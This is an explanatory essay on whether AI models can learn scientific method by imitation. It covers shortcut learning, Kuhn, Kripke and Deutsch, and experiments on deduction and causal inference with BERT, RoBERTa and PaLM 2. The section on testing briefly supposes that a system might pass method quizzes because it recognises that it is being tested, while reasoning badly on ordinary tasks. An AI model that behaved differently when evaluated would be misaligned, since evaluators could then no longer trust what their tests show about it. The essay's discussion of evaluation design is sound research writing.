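# Can an AI learn the methods of science and philosophy by imitation?

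## What it would mean to learn a method from examples

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the procedure that sets them. Much of the training of language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI research assistants, is imitation, in which the parameters are adjusted until the model reproduces text that people or other models have written. A network can learn facts and turns of phrase this way. Machine-learning researchers and philosophers disagree about whether it can also learn a method of inquiry, as a doctoral student does over several years in a laboratory or a philosophy seminar. No known experiment trains a network on "the philosophy of science" as a whole, but researchers have worked on parts of it, such as judging whether an inference is valid or choosing which experiment to run.

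Science students are taught not to infer a cause from a correlation alone. People who carry lighters, for example, develop lung cancer more often than people who don't. Suppose a health department asks two AI systems what to do about this. The first replies that correlation does not imply causation but, when asked for a plan, drafts a campaign against carrying lighters. The second asks how many of the lighter-carriers smoke and proposes comparing smokers who carry lighters with smokers who use matches. Only the second follows the rule, even if it never states it. The word "alone" matters too, because some correlations come with other evidence of a cause. If researchers assign a drug at random and the treated group recovers faster, the correlation does support a causal claim. A system that objected to this claim by saying that correlation does not imply causation would also be misapplying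 the rule.

A rule of this kind is a methodological norm, which is a standard for how to carry out an inquiry rather than a fact about its subject. The worry about imitation is that a network may learn a shortcut instead of the norm. A shortcut is a surface feature of the training examples that predicts the right answer without the reasoning that should lead to it.

### How imitation training works

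Imitation training needs a teacher, whose outputs set the standard, and a student, the network that copies them. The teacher can be a person, a program or another model. Each training example pairs an input with whatever the teacher produced in response. The student reads the input and assigns a probability to every possible output, and the training procedure then computes a penalty, the loss:

$$L = -\ln p(\text{teacher's output} \mid \text{input})$$

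Suppose the input gives the lighter statistics and asks whether lighters cause cancer, and the teacher answered "not shown". If the student gives that answer a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The procedure shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many such steps, the probability might rise to 0.8, which would reduce the loss to 0.22. At a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The student predicts longer outputs one word at a time, and the total loss is the sum of the losses on each word. If it gives the three words of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02.

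Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning when the student is a language model and behavioural cloning when it is an agent that copies actions, such as the moves of a robot arm. (In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model makes its own attempts and a score takes the teacher's place.)

Nothing in the formula refers to reasons. For example, a teacher might label 1,000 short reports of medical studies, half of them surveys and half randomised trials, marking the causal claim "not supported" for every survey and "supported" for every trial. If the word "linked" appears in 480 of the 500 surveys and only 20 of the trials, a student that looks only for "linked" will be right 96 per cent of the time, with an average loss of about 0.17, against 0.69 for a student that guesses at random. A student that works out how each study assigned its treatment can reduce the loss to zero. Training therefore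 pushes students somewhat toward the norm, but only because of the 40 reports where the word predicts the wrong label. If the word had appeared in every survey and no trial, the two students would have had identical losses, and training would not have favoured either.

### Building a reasoner from parts

Engineers can build a system from modules, each a network trained for a single operation such as proposing a hypothesis or updating a belief, instead of training one network to do everything. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from Conjecture, a London start-up that works on AI safety, describes a design along these lines. Conjecture wanted a machine's skill to have the same sources as a person's, so that a chess program, for instance, would play well for the same reasons a strong human player does. It wanted to reproduce the steps of human thought, not simulate neurons. Any code or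 network could carry out those steps, as long as the abstraction did not "leak", meaning that nothing unaccounted for went on in the background. The company used the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody knows how, and it meant to keep the amount of Magic small and keep track of where it was in the system.

A second text, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), described the method in more detail. Developers would train language models for specific and predictable tasks, build the system component by component, use language models sparingly and keep a human in the loop. Conjecture withheld the technical details because, it said, most other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. It conceded that its own approach was slower. It compared that approach to the chess program Deep Blue, which took a great deal of custom human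 work, and the other developers' approach to AlphaZero, which is stronger and in one sense simpler.

Dividing a system into modules makes the question about norms easier to ask. One can check whether the belief-updating module updates correctly without deciding whether the whole system is a good scientist. But a module that learned by imitation can contain a shortcut, just as a large network can. Such a shortcut is a leak in Conjecture's sense, because the module appears to carry out a step of reasoning while something else produces the answer. The system must also call on its modules at the right times, since even a flawless experiment-planner doesn't help if the system never uses it.

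### What scientists do and what they ought to do

Philosophers of science study the norms themselves, including confirmation (when evidence supports a hypothesis, and how strongly), refutation (when evidence should lead scientists to give one up), explanation, and theory choice (how to decide between theories that all fit the data). *Deep Learning Applied to Scientific Discovery* (Vervoort, Shevlin and colleagues, 2021) argues that such problems, along with the nature of causation and unification, come up in practice as soon as physicists build networks to find laws in data. One of its cases is Wu and Tegmark's "AI Physicist", which arrives at simple laws because its designers wrote a version of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, into the loss function. This puts a norm into a machine without imitation, since nobody showed the program examples of physicists choosing simple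 theories.

Some philosophers of science describe how scientists reason, some prescribe how they should, and many do both. The difference matters for imitation because a teacher's outputs record how the teacher actually reasoned. Suppose a teacher wrongly infers causation from correlation alone in one case out of ten, with no pattern to the errors. The student gets the lowest average loss, about 0.33, by giving the wrong answer a probability of 0.1. A student that had learned the norm and gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 would have a higher loss, about 0.47. If the errors have a pattern, perhaps because the teacher is less careful when the conclusion is welcome, the student minimizes its loss by learning that pattern too.

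In the postscript to the second edition of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn answered the charge that he slid from what scientists do to what they ought to do. He replied that a theory of how science works has consequences for how scientists should behave if science is to succeed. And since scientists developed their methods in response to success and failure, the fact that they behave as the theory recommends is evidence for it. If Kuhn is right, a record of scientific practice is a fair guide to the norms of science, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train an AI on it. But his argument concerns methods that a community has kept because they worked, and any particular collection of papers or transcripts will also contain much that did not work.

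### Learning from worked problems

Kuhn contributes more directly by describing how scientists learn their trade, and his account seems at first to support learning by imitation. He thinks that students, early on, find out what a theory implies about nature by doing problems. He rejects the common view that the knowledge lies in the theory and the rules for applying it, and that students do problems only to practice what they have already learned. He calls the shared worked problems "exemplars", and they are what he first had in mind when he chose the word "paradigm".

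His main example is Newton's second law, $f = ma$, which he describes as a "law-sketch". Physicists hardly ever calculate with it in that form. For a falling body it becomes

$$mg = m\frac{d^2s}{dt^2},$$

and for a simple pendulum

$$mg\sin\theta = -ml\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}.$$

For two coupled oscillators, Newton's second law, f = ma, becomes a pair of equations, and for a gyroscope its resemblance to the original is even harder to see. No formula specifies which version the student should write down. Kuhn says students regularly report that they read a chapter, understood it perfectly and then could not do the problems at the end. They overcome this difficulty when they come to see the new problem as like one they have already solved.

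Kuhn argues that research proceeds the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he learned to see this motion as similar to a pendulum's. Huygens then analyzed a solid pendulum by imagining it as a collection of Galileo's point-pendulums that could be released from one another in mid-swing. Daniel Bernoulli worked out the speed of water flowing from a tank by treating the flow like Huygens's pendulum. All three problems fall under a single law, "Actual descent equals potential ascent", but Kuhn remarks that these words would convey almost nothing to someone who did not know the problems.

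If Kuhn is right, scientists also work mostly without explicit rules, so a network's lack of them should not count against it. He also did not think the scientists' skill was impossible to mechanize, and he mentions that he was experimenting with a computer program to study it at an elementary level.

Three features of Kuhn's account give less support to the idea that an AI could learn a method by imitation. His students work through problems themselves, often with an instructor's help, rather than just reading finished solutions. He also says that this kind of learning is not "exclusively verbal", because students meet the words together with concrete cases of their use, including real springs and pendulums in a laboratory, whereas a language model that copies text has only the words. Finally, in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, he says that students can learn from exemplars to design a new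 version of a known law, but that the invention of new theories cannot be taught this way.

Kuhn's view of shared values further complicates copying a method. Scientists all prize consistency, for example, but apply it differently. If every scientist treated each anomaly as a crisis, science would stop, and if none ever did, there would be few or no revolutions. Kuhn suggests that this variation may be how a community spreads its risks. Some questions of method, then, may have no single right answer for a teacher to give, and a student that settled on the majority's response would lose the variation the community needs.

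### Many rules fit the same examples

Kuhn's students somehow get from a finite number of worked problems to the right way of handling the next one. Ludwig Wittgenstein saw a puzzle in this, and Saul Kripke gave the puzzle its best-known form in 1982. Imagine someone who has done many additions, none of them involving a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer ought to be 5, because the rule she has been following all along under the name "plus" was really another function, "quus":

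$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has done fits both functions. She might reply that she was taught a procedure, to count the two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Her disposition to say 125 doesn't settle the matter either, because dispositions include a tendency to make mistakes, and they concern what she will answer, while the dispute is about what she should answer. Kripke's own solution appeals to the community. Other people count her as meaning addition when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Most commentators hesitate to attribute this solution to Wittgenstein.

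Kuhn gives a version from physics in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*. Ohm's law says that current equals voltage divided by resistance. An observer who studied how a group of physicists used the law could define "resistance" as voltage divided by current, or as the reading on a Wheatstone bridge, an instrument for comparing resistances. Both definitions might fit everything the group had ever done. Then an experimenter applies a higher voltage than anyone has used before, and the ratio of voltage to current changes. If she defines resistance by the bridge, she has found a deviation from Ohm's law. If she defines it as the ratio, the law is true by definition, so she has found that resistance changes with voltage. She would do different follow-up research depending on which definition she used.

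Low loss on the examples, even zero loss, therefore does not determine what a network trained by imitation has learned. The network that looks for "linked" is an ordinary example of a quus-adder. But the argument cannot show that networks are unable to learn norms, because it applies equally to children learning to add, and nearly all of them learn plus. It is an empirical question which of the rules that fit the examples a learner tends to settle on, and whether it learns the norm depends on the answer.

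*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues found that networks could memorise random labels perfectly, but that the same kind of network did well on new cases when the labels were real and the data had structure. This is mildly reassuring, because it shows that networks with ample room to memorise everything still tend to find regularities. Unfortunately, "surveys say *linked*" is also a regularity, and a network could learn it instead of the norm. A teacher can add examples that separate the norm from a rival rule, as the sums above 57 separate plus from quus, but only for rivals the teacher has thought of.

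### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computation, has an objection that would apply even if learners always found the right rule. In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues that the ability to create new explanations distinguishes people from everything else, and that they create them by conjecture and criticism. He quotes Karl Popper: "We do not discover new facts or new effects by copying them". Deutsch argues that thinking of a general intelligence as a machine for turning experiences and rewards into behaviour is as futile as treating infections by balancing the bodily humours.

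The full essay makes this point more precisely with a thought experiment, which readers quote and dispute in the LessWrong thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. Suppose you want a program that explains dark matter, and you specify the job by listing the explanations you would accept. If the program prints one of them, it has created nothing, because you had to think of the explanation yourself to write the list. Imitation training looks uncomfortably like this, with the teacher's outputs as the list.

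One commenter in the thread replied that you can specify a check without knowing the answer, by having the program generate hypotheses and compare their consequences with the data. Another thought this unhelpful, since one could just as well define sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms. Both are probably right. A check gets around the problem of the list, but it doesn't make the search feasible, and pure imitation has no check. Reproducing a listed explanation is not discovery, but the thought experiment doesn't show that a network fitted to the list can only produce items from it when given a new problem. People have to examine case by case whether anything else it produces is a good explanation.

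Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that early humans who copied an elder making fire had to guess what each action was for, such as why he cut a groove in the wood and why he put dry kindling in it. Apes copy without such guesses and can copy only simple behaviour. Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs on evidence, cannot supply the guesses either, he says, because it can only adjust or choose among guesses that already exist. He concludes that people who want to build a general intelligence will have to stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

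This is a useful warning about the word "imitation", which covers both copying movements and understanding what they are for. The loss measures the copying, but Deutsch does not establish that training on it can never produce the understanding. A learner with a good guess about why the elder is cutting a groove will predict his next move better than a learner who only remembers the last few. A loss that rewards prediction therefore also rewards whatever serves the same function as such guesses, at least where the examples are varied enough for it to improve prediction. Deutsch is also concerned with inventing theories, which is more than following a norm. Holding back from a causal conclusion requires criticizing an existing idea, and a system might learn to do that without ever inventing a theory.

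Deutsch later met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on September 24, 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman described a hypothetical GPT-8 that solves quantum gravity and can explain why it picked that problem and how it reached the solution. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. The concession is narrow, since he wants to see the choice of problem as well as the answer.

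### Four tests

If the arguments don't settle the matter, researchers have to find out by experiment what a given network has learned. They can do this in four ways.

Researchers can test what a network has learned by giving it new problems. Developers routinely hold back part of their data for this purpose, and good results on unseen cases suggest, as Freeborn notes, that a network has done more than memorise. But to tell a norm from a shortcut, the new cases must come from a different source than the training data. The network that looks for "linked" will score about 96 per cent on fresh reports from the same journals, because they share the same habits of wording. It will do no better than chance on reports from a field where "linked" is used for surveys and trials alike. Success on problems that differ in kind from those in training is called transfer, and it is the result that matters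 when judging whether a network has learned a norm.

Testers can change the wording without changing the problem. If they remove "linked" from a survey report, or add it to a trial report, the verdict should stay the same. An equally informative edit changes the problem but little of the wording. If "a lottery assigned the drug" replaces "participants chose the drug", the verdict should flip. These edits take little work but, like the extra sums above 57, they can reveal reliance only on cues that somebody already suspected.

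Researchers can look inside a network to see what it has learned. Vervoort and colleagues describe SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues trained on the motion of a damped pendulum. Everything SciNet recorded about a given pendulum had to pass through three internal units. It predicted later positions with an error below 2 per cent of the amplitude, and it stored the spring constant in one unit, the damping factor in another, and nothing in the third. A physicist would have used the same two quantities. For a norm, there is no such agreed quantity to look for. A researcher might search for a signal that tracks whether a study assigned its treatment at random. But a network can carry information that it never uses, so the researcher would then have to alter the signal and see whether the verdict changed. Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" holds that networks often form internal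 models of real regularities, but that these models are fragmentary and line up poorly with the natural variables of the subject. He developed it on cases from geometry, algebra and games, and leaves its extension to language models for later work. If it extends to them, a network might apply the causal norm in medicine but not in economics.

Testers can also watch what a system does when it isn't being examined on method. They can give it a goal, some survey data and the means to run an experiment, without mentioning causation. The system that drafted the lighter campaign might pass any quiz about correlation, because it can tell from the questions that method is being tested, which it couldn't tell from an ordinary task. Testers also need to check where the good behaviour comes from. A language model that acts by itself works inside a scaffold, the surrounding program that prompts it and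 runs its tools. If the scaffold includes the line "always check for confounders", the model may be following a norm supplied by the person who wrote the scaffold rather than one it has learned.

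## Learning from labels which inferences are valid

Judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises is one of the easiest norms of reasoning to test. For simple enough problems, a program can always work out the right answer, so researchers can generate as many correctly labeled examples as they like. If labels alone can teach a network any norm of reasoning, they ought to teach it this one. Researchers tried this with deduction in 2022 and with causal inference in 2023. The language models they used are now old, but others have since returned to the same problems with newer networks and different training.

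### A logic small enough to check

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces SimpleLogic, a collection of deduction problems. Each problem has facts, rules and a query. A fact is a statement about someone called Alice, such as "Alice is kind". A rule has up to three conditions and one conclusion, as in "If kind and quiet, then wise". The query is a single statement about Alice, labelled True if it follows from the facts and rules and False otherwise. The adjectives come from a list of 150 and their meanings play no part, so some problems include rules such as "If careless, then elegant".

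A procedure called forward chaining settles every query. It starts from the facts, finds the rules whose conditions all hold, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Suppose that Alice is kind and quiet, and that there are three rules:

- If kind and quiet, then wise.
- If wise, then proud.
- If wise and bold, then rich.

The first pass adds "wise" and the second adds "proud". The rule about being rich never applies, because nothing establishes that Alice is bold. "Alice is proud" is therefore True, with a proof two steps deep, and "Alice is rich" is False. The real problems have between 5 and 30 adjectives, up to 120 rules, and depths from 0 to 6, where a depth of 0 means the query is already among the facts.

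Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to output the label. They first proved that BERT could in principle do the job, by choosing its parameters by hand. BERT passes its input through twelve layers of computation. In their construction one layer parses the text, and each later layer carries out one pass of forward chaining. To apply a rule, a layer adds up three numbers, one per condition (if a rule has fewer than three conditions, dummy conditions that always hold fill the gaps). The number is at least 0.8 for a condition that holds and at most 0.2 for one that has not been shown to hold. If $s$ is the sum, the layer computes

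$$10\,[\max(0,\, s-2.3) - \max(0,\, s-2.4)].$$

The result is 1 when all three conditions hold, because $s$ is then at least 2.4, and 0 otherwise, because $s$ is then at most 2.2. The hand-built network solved every problem up to ten steps deep, so lack of capacity would not explain any failure by a trained BERT.

### Two ways of drawing the examples

There is more than one reasonable way to sample problems for training. Sampling uniformly is a bad idea, because over 99.99 per cent of all possible problems have the maximum number of adjectives and rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods. In "Rule-Priority" (rules-first) sampling, they generated random facts and rules, then computed the label by forward chaining. In "Label-Priority" (labels-first) sampling, they first marked each adjective True or False, then generated random facts and rules that agreed with the marks.

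Both methods can produce any problem in SimpleLogic and differ only in how often they produce each kind. The laws of logic are the same in both samples, so a network that had learned them would do equally well on both.

BERT did not. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, after training on several hundred thousand problems from one sample.

| Training sample | Test sample | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
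|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

BERT was almost perfect on new problems from the sample it had trained on, but on the other sample it sometimes did little better than chance, even on proofs only two steps deep. Anyone who had run only the first test would have concluded that it could reason.

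An obvious remedy is to train on both samples together. After this training, BERT scored at least 95.6 per cent at every depth on new problems from the mixture. But its accuracy at depth six fell to 55.2 per cent when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the labels-first method so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

### Cues that come with the logic

BERT had learned shortcuts that came from the logic of the problems, rather than from habits of wording like the use of "linked" in the imaginary medical reports. Adding a rule to a problem can never make a provable statement unprovable, which logicians call monotonicity, so problems with more rules tend to have more True answers. In the rules-first sample, the answer is True for about half of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7 per cent of those with 80. Counting the rules is therefore a sensible way to guess the answer,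 but it doesn't prove it. The average number of conditions per rule is another cue, since a rule with three conditions is harder to trigger than a rule with one.

To find out whether BERT was using the number of rules as a cue, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the rules-first sample, in which True and False were about equally common at each number of rules up to 80. The BERT trained on the original sample dropped from 95.5 to 88.3 per cent on balanced problems of depth six. Training on the balanced sample instead raised BERT's score on labels-first problems of the same depth from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent, but most of the gap remained.

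They argue that nobody could remove all the cues. Their method of balancing was to discard surplus examples. If a share $p$ of the problems with some feature are True, then making half of them False without ending up with fewer such problems takes a starting sample that is larger by a factor of

$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

Of the problems with 15 facts, 90.8 per cent are True, so the starting sample has to be more than five times as large. Of those that also have an average rule length in a certain narrow range, 97.5 per cent are True, and the sample has to be 20 times as large. If they also have exactly 58 rules, 99.1 per cent are True, and it has to be almost 56 times as large. These are only three cues, and all are easy to describe. Any combination of cues is also a cue, and some combinations may be too complicated for a person to think of.

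This is a strong argument against balancing a sample by discarding examples, but a weaker argument that learning to reason from data is hopeless, because a sample can be balanced in other ways. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, edited the problems instead. They removed facts or rules from a provable problem until the query no longer followed, and added others to keep the totals similar. They also turned unprovable problems into provable ones by adding a rule that completed a proof and deleting an existing rule. These edits produced pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite labels. Mixing the pairs into a rules-first sample reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the label from 0.277 to 0.019.

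Vompa and Tammet also noticed a cue that earlier work had left in place. Researchers usually matched True and False problems for difficulty by reasoning backward from the query. But when one reasons forward from the facts, the False problems in such a sample are mostly shallow, so depth partly predicts the answer. This cue went unnoticed for years in one of the simplest reasoning datasets available, which supports the warning about cues nobody has thought of.

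The edited pairs were not enough by themselves. Vompa and Tammet trained small networks on rules-first problems and tested them on labels-first ones. For problems no larger or deeper than those in training, the pairs made no measurable difference to networks that learned from verdicts alone. They added about 7 points when the networks also learned to write out proofs. (On problems that were both larger and deeper, the pairs added about 8 points either way.)

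### Teaching the steps of a proof

A natural response to Zhang and colleagues is to train the model on the steps of each proof as well as the labels. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) tried this on the same problems in *Reasoning in Transformers*. After reproducing BERT's failure, they trained a similar model, BART, to write a whole proof and then the verdict. It did no better overall. After training on rules-first problems, it scored 75.2 per cent on labels-first problems, whereas plain BERT had scored about 85. But BART scored only 84.5 per cent even on rules-first problems, so it had not really learned to write proofs, and the experiment is little evidence of how a model that had learned to would perform.

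They then divided the proofs into nearly four million single steps and trained BART to name the next rule to apply. An ordinary program checked whether the rule's conditions held. If they did, it added the conclusion to the facts and returned the updated problem to BART. If they didn't, it left the facts unchanged and had BART name another rule. This system scored above 99.8 per cent on every combination of training and test sample.

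The likely reason is that the old cues don't help with the new task. The number of rules in a problem helps a student guess whether the query is True, but not choose which rule to apply next. The checking program also helped by keeping track of everything proved so far. BART still contributed substantially, since over 99 per cent of the proofs contained no faulty or missing step. In one of its rare kinds of mistake, it wrote "courageous" where the rule had "fearless", because it had learned from ordinary English that the words are near-synonyms. This is an error in a logic where the adjectives mean nothing, and a small example of what Conjecture called a leak.

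A checker is not always necessary. Vompa and Tammet's networks learned two separate tasks on the same problems, giving an immediate verdict and writing out the forward-chaining steps. Neither answer could draw on the other, but practice at writing steps still raised the accuracy of the immediate verdicts by an average of 19 points on labels-first problems of familiar size and depth. In networks with enough layers, immediate verdicts became nearly as accurate as written reasoning, even on problems with more adjectives or a different structure. For proofs deeper than those in training, the networks still needed to write the steps down. Zhang and colleagues' hand-built BERT suggests a reason. If each layer performs one pass of forward chaining, a network that answers immediately can make only as many passes as it has layers, but writing the steps down lets it make more.

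*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) gives a mathematical account of why intermediate steps make learning easier. The task is to decide whether an odd number of ones appear among certain digits of a string. Changing any one of those digits reverses the answer, so a network that looks at only some of them learns nothing about the label. Training on final answers alone takes a great many updates, but if the training data also includes the intermediate results, the network can learn the task in a single update. Labels alone also work poorly for SimpleLogic, but there the reason is that the problem has too many partial cues, whereas parity has none.

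A network doesn't have to copy the steps from anyone, either. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, But Only With the Right Data* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which the network writes its own steps and the reward depends only on the final answer. In one experiment, a network trained on problems that required at most four steps along a chain went on to solve problems that required up to eleven. This result depends on having enough simple problems in the training set. Vompa and Tammet observe that recent open models trained with reinforcement learning deduce accurately when they write out their reasoning and less accurately when they must answer at once. BERT's failure in 2022 was therefore due to a particular kind of training and doesn't show a limit of neural networks in general.

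### From correlation to causation

Deduction is only a small part of scientific reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparable test of whether models can judge when correlations justify a causal claim. The dataset, Corr2Cause, has more than 200,000 problems. Each contains the correlations among two to six variables, a causal claim about two of them, and a label marking the inference as valid or invalid.

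The labels come from causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Jin and colleagues used a program to generate the possible graphs, work out which correlations each would produce, and group together the graphs with the same correlations. Statistics alone cannot distinguish the graphs in a group, so a claim is labeled valid if it is true in all of them and invalid otherwise.

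Suppose that A and C each correlate with B, but A and C are independent of each other. There can be no arrow between A and C, and there must be one between B and each of the others. That leaves four possibilities:

- A → B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C
- A → B ← C

In either chain, one end affects the other through B, so A and C would correlate. They would also correlate if B caused both. They are independent only in the last graph, so B must be their common effect, and the claim "A directly causes B" is valid. Jin and colleagues give the example of junk food and television, which in their story both correlate with obesity but are independent of each other.

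Suppose instead that A and C correlate, but that the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B. The common-effect graph no longer fits, but the other three do. "A directly causes B" is true in only one of those three, so the claim is invalid. An experimenter could learn more by changing B and watching A and C, but a Corr2Cause problem doesn't allow experiments.

All this assumes that the graphs contain no loops, that no two influences cancel out exactly, and that no variables are missing from the list. In practice, the main worry is usually a missing variable, like smoking in the lighter example. In Corr2Cause, a correlation between just two variables fails to support a causal claim only because either one could be the cause of the other. So a system could master this dataset without learning to look for a confounder that the problem didn't mention.

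The two reasons are easy to confuse. Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to turn some of the problems into everyday stories with explanations. One story describes a closed system of two variables, ice cream sales and swimming pool attendance. GPT-4 was given the correct verdict, but explained it by saying that hot weather might be driving both. A closed system of two variables rules out a third variable such as weather. The claim that ice cream sales drive pool attendance fails because pool attendance might just as well be driving ice cream sales.

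### What the fine-tuned models had learned

Only about 15 per cent of the test claims are valid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would be 85 per cent accurate. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's "valid" verdicts that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of the valid claims that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On a scale from 0 to 100, always answering "invalid" scores 0 and always answering "valid" scores about 26. The April 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old, scored 29 without any special training.

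Models fine-tuned on the labels did well on the original test but much worse on altered versions of it. The best of the 17 fine-tuned models, with a score of 94.74, was RoBERTa-Large MNLI, a relative of BERT already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Jin and colleagues then altered the test in two ways that left every correct answer unchanged. When they paraphrased the claims, for example by replacing "directly causes" with "directly affects", the model's score fell to 55.45. When they kept the wording but renamed the variables, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X, it fell to 67.87. The other models' scores fell too, with GPT2-Large going from 94.29 to 31.99 when the variables were renamed.

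They had designed these tests after looking for cues in the data. The phrase "a cause for" and fragments like "for D but" were much more common in invalid claims than in valid ones. With the new letters, RoBERTa-Large MNLI found only 18 per cent of the valid claims of the form "B is a cause for A, but not a direct one", whereas it had found all of them before.

The drop on the renaming test is stronger evidence against the model than the drop on the rephrasing test. Narrow training can damage a model's command of language, so a model might have learned something about causal graphs and still fail on "influences B through some mediator(s)", one of the new phrasings. That explanation fits the renaming test less well, since nothing about a causal graph depends on its letters. Even so, 67.87 is far above what guessing would achieve, so RoBERTa-Large MNLI had learned something that still worked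 with the new letters. The test doesn't show whether this was part of the rule or another cue.

### Putting the method in the prompt

Corr2Cause problems have a standard solution, the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It first connects every variable to every other, then deletes the connection between any two that are independent, either outright or when some other variable is held fixed. Next it looks for the common-effect pattern, and finally it adds any other arrows it can without creating more such patterns. In the example above, it would delete the connection between A and C, find that both remain connected to B, and point both arrows at B.

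In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) turned this algorithm into eight questions, a strategy they call PC-SUBQ. They put the questions to a language model one at a time, each with a few worked examples, and included earlier answers where later questions needed them. The last question is whether the claim holds in the resulting graph. The strategy changes none of the model's parameters. Google's PaLM 2 had an F1 score of 64 with the eight questions, compared with 30 with an ordinary prompt that included worked examples. All five models they tried did better with the eight questions than with any of the other prompts, including one that only suggested using the PC algorithm.

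Sgouritsa and colleagues also tested for sensitivity to wording, but they changed the letters and phrases in their own prompts, while Jin and colleagues changed the test problems. The comparison is still useful because both methods stop the examples from matching the questions. PaLM 2's score did not fall with new letters and fell only slightly with new phrasing. It did worse on problems with five or six variables. Its nearly perfect accuracy on problems with two or four variables is less impressive than it sounds, because every claim in those groups is invalid.

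PaLM 2 could evidently carry out most steps of a causal argument when told which step came next. The researchers supplied the plan and ensured that the system followed it, so the norm, in the terms used earlier, was in the scaffold. PC-SUBQ is therefore good evidence that a model can follow a method, but no evidence that it would choose one.

### Training on one axiom at a time

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) also used yes-or-no labels, but each training set demonstrated a single rule. One was transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. This holds under the assumptions they adopt but not for causes in general, since A might also affect C by another route that cancels the effect. A typical example reads "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." They trained a network of 67 million parameters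 from scratch on 175,000 such examples, so it could not have learned the rule from other text.

The training problems were chains of three to six variables, some with randomly reversed arrows. The tests included longer chains, sentences in shuffled order, longer variable names and graphs with branches. On nine-variable chains with shuffled sentences and some reversed arrows, the best versions of the network scored 76 per cent. A version trained only on chains without reversed arrows scored 61, so variety in the training examples helped a good deal. On branching graphs of twelve variables, the best version scored 71 per cent, compared with 50 for random guessing and 86 for GPT-4. The network did transfer what it had learned to graphs larger and more densely connected than any it had trained on, but its accuracy declined steadily as the graphs grew.

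Another result is less clear. The network scored 94 per cent on six-variable chains in which every arrow was reversed. Vashishtha and colleagues describe this structure as absent from the training data, but by their count one training set contained about 12,000 fully reversed chains, and the same random procedure produced the other training sets that had reversed arrows.

They also taught d-separation, the rule for reading off from a graph which variables are independent. This proved harder. The small network scored 70 per cent on branching graphs of five variables and was close to chance at twelve. Llama 3.1, a pretrained model with eight billion parameters, did better after the same training, with 80 per cent at five variables and 67 at twelve, having started at chance. It also improved on CLEAR, an independent test of causal reasoning. Its accuracy on d-separation rose from 60 to 70 per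 cent for yes-or-no questions and from 33 to 50 for multiple choice, a format it had not trained on. (The paper's introduction puts the first starting figure at 30, but the results table has 60.)

Vashishtha and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned Llama models on Corr2Cause, without training them on any of its problems. Fine-tuning on transitivity raised F1 from 18 to 37, but fine-tuning on d-separation raised it only to 20. This is puzzling, because solving these problems properly takes d-separation to work out the graph from the independences, and then transitivity to trace causes along it. Since training on d-separation helped so little, the models may not be solving the problems that way. Nearly three-quarters of the transitivity model's "valid" verdicts were also wrong. Its F1 is higher than always answering "valid" would give, but far below what mastery of the rule would give.

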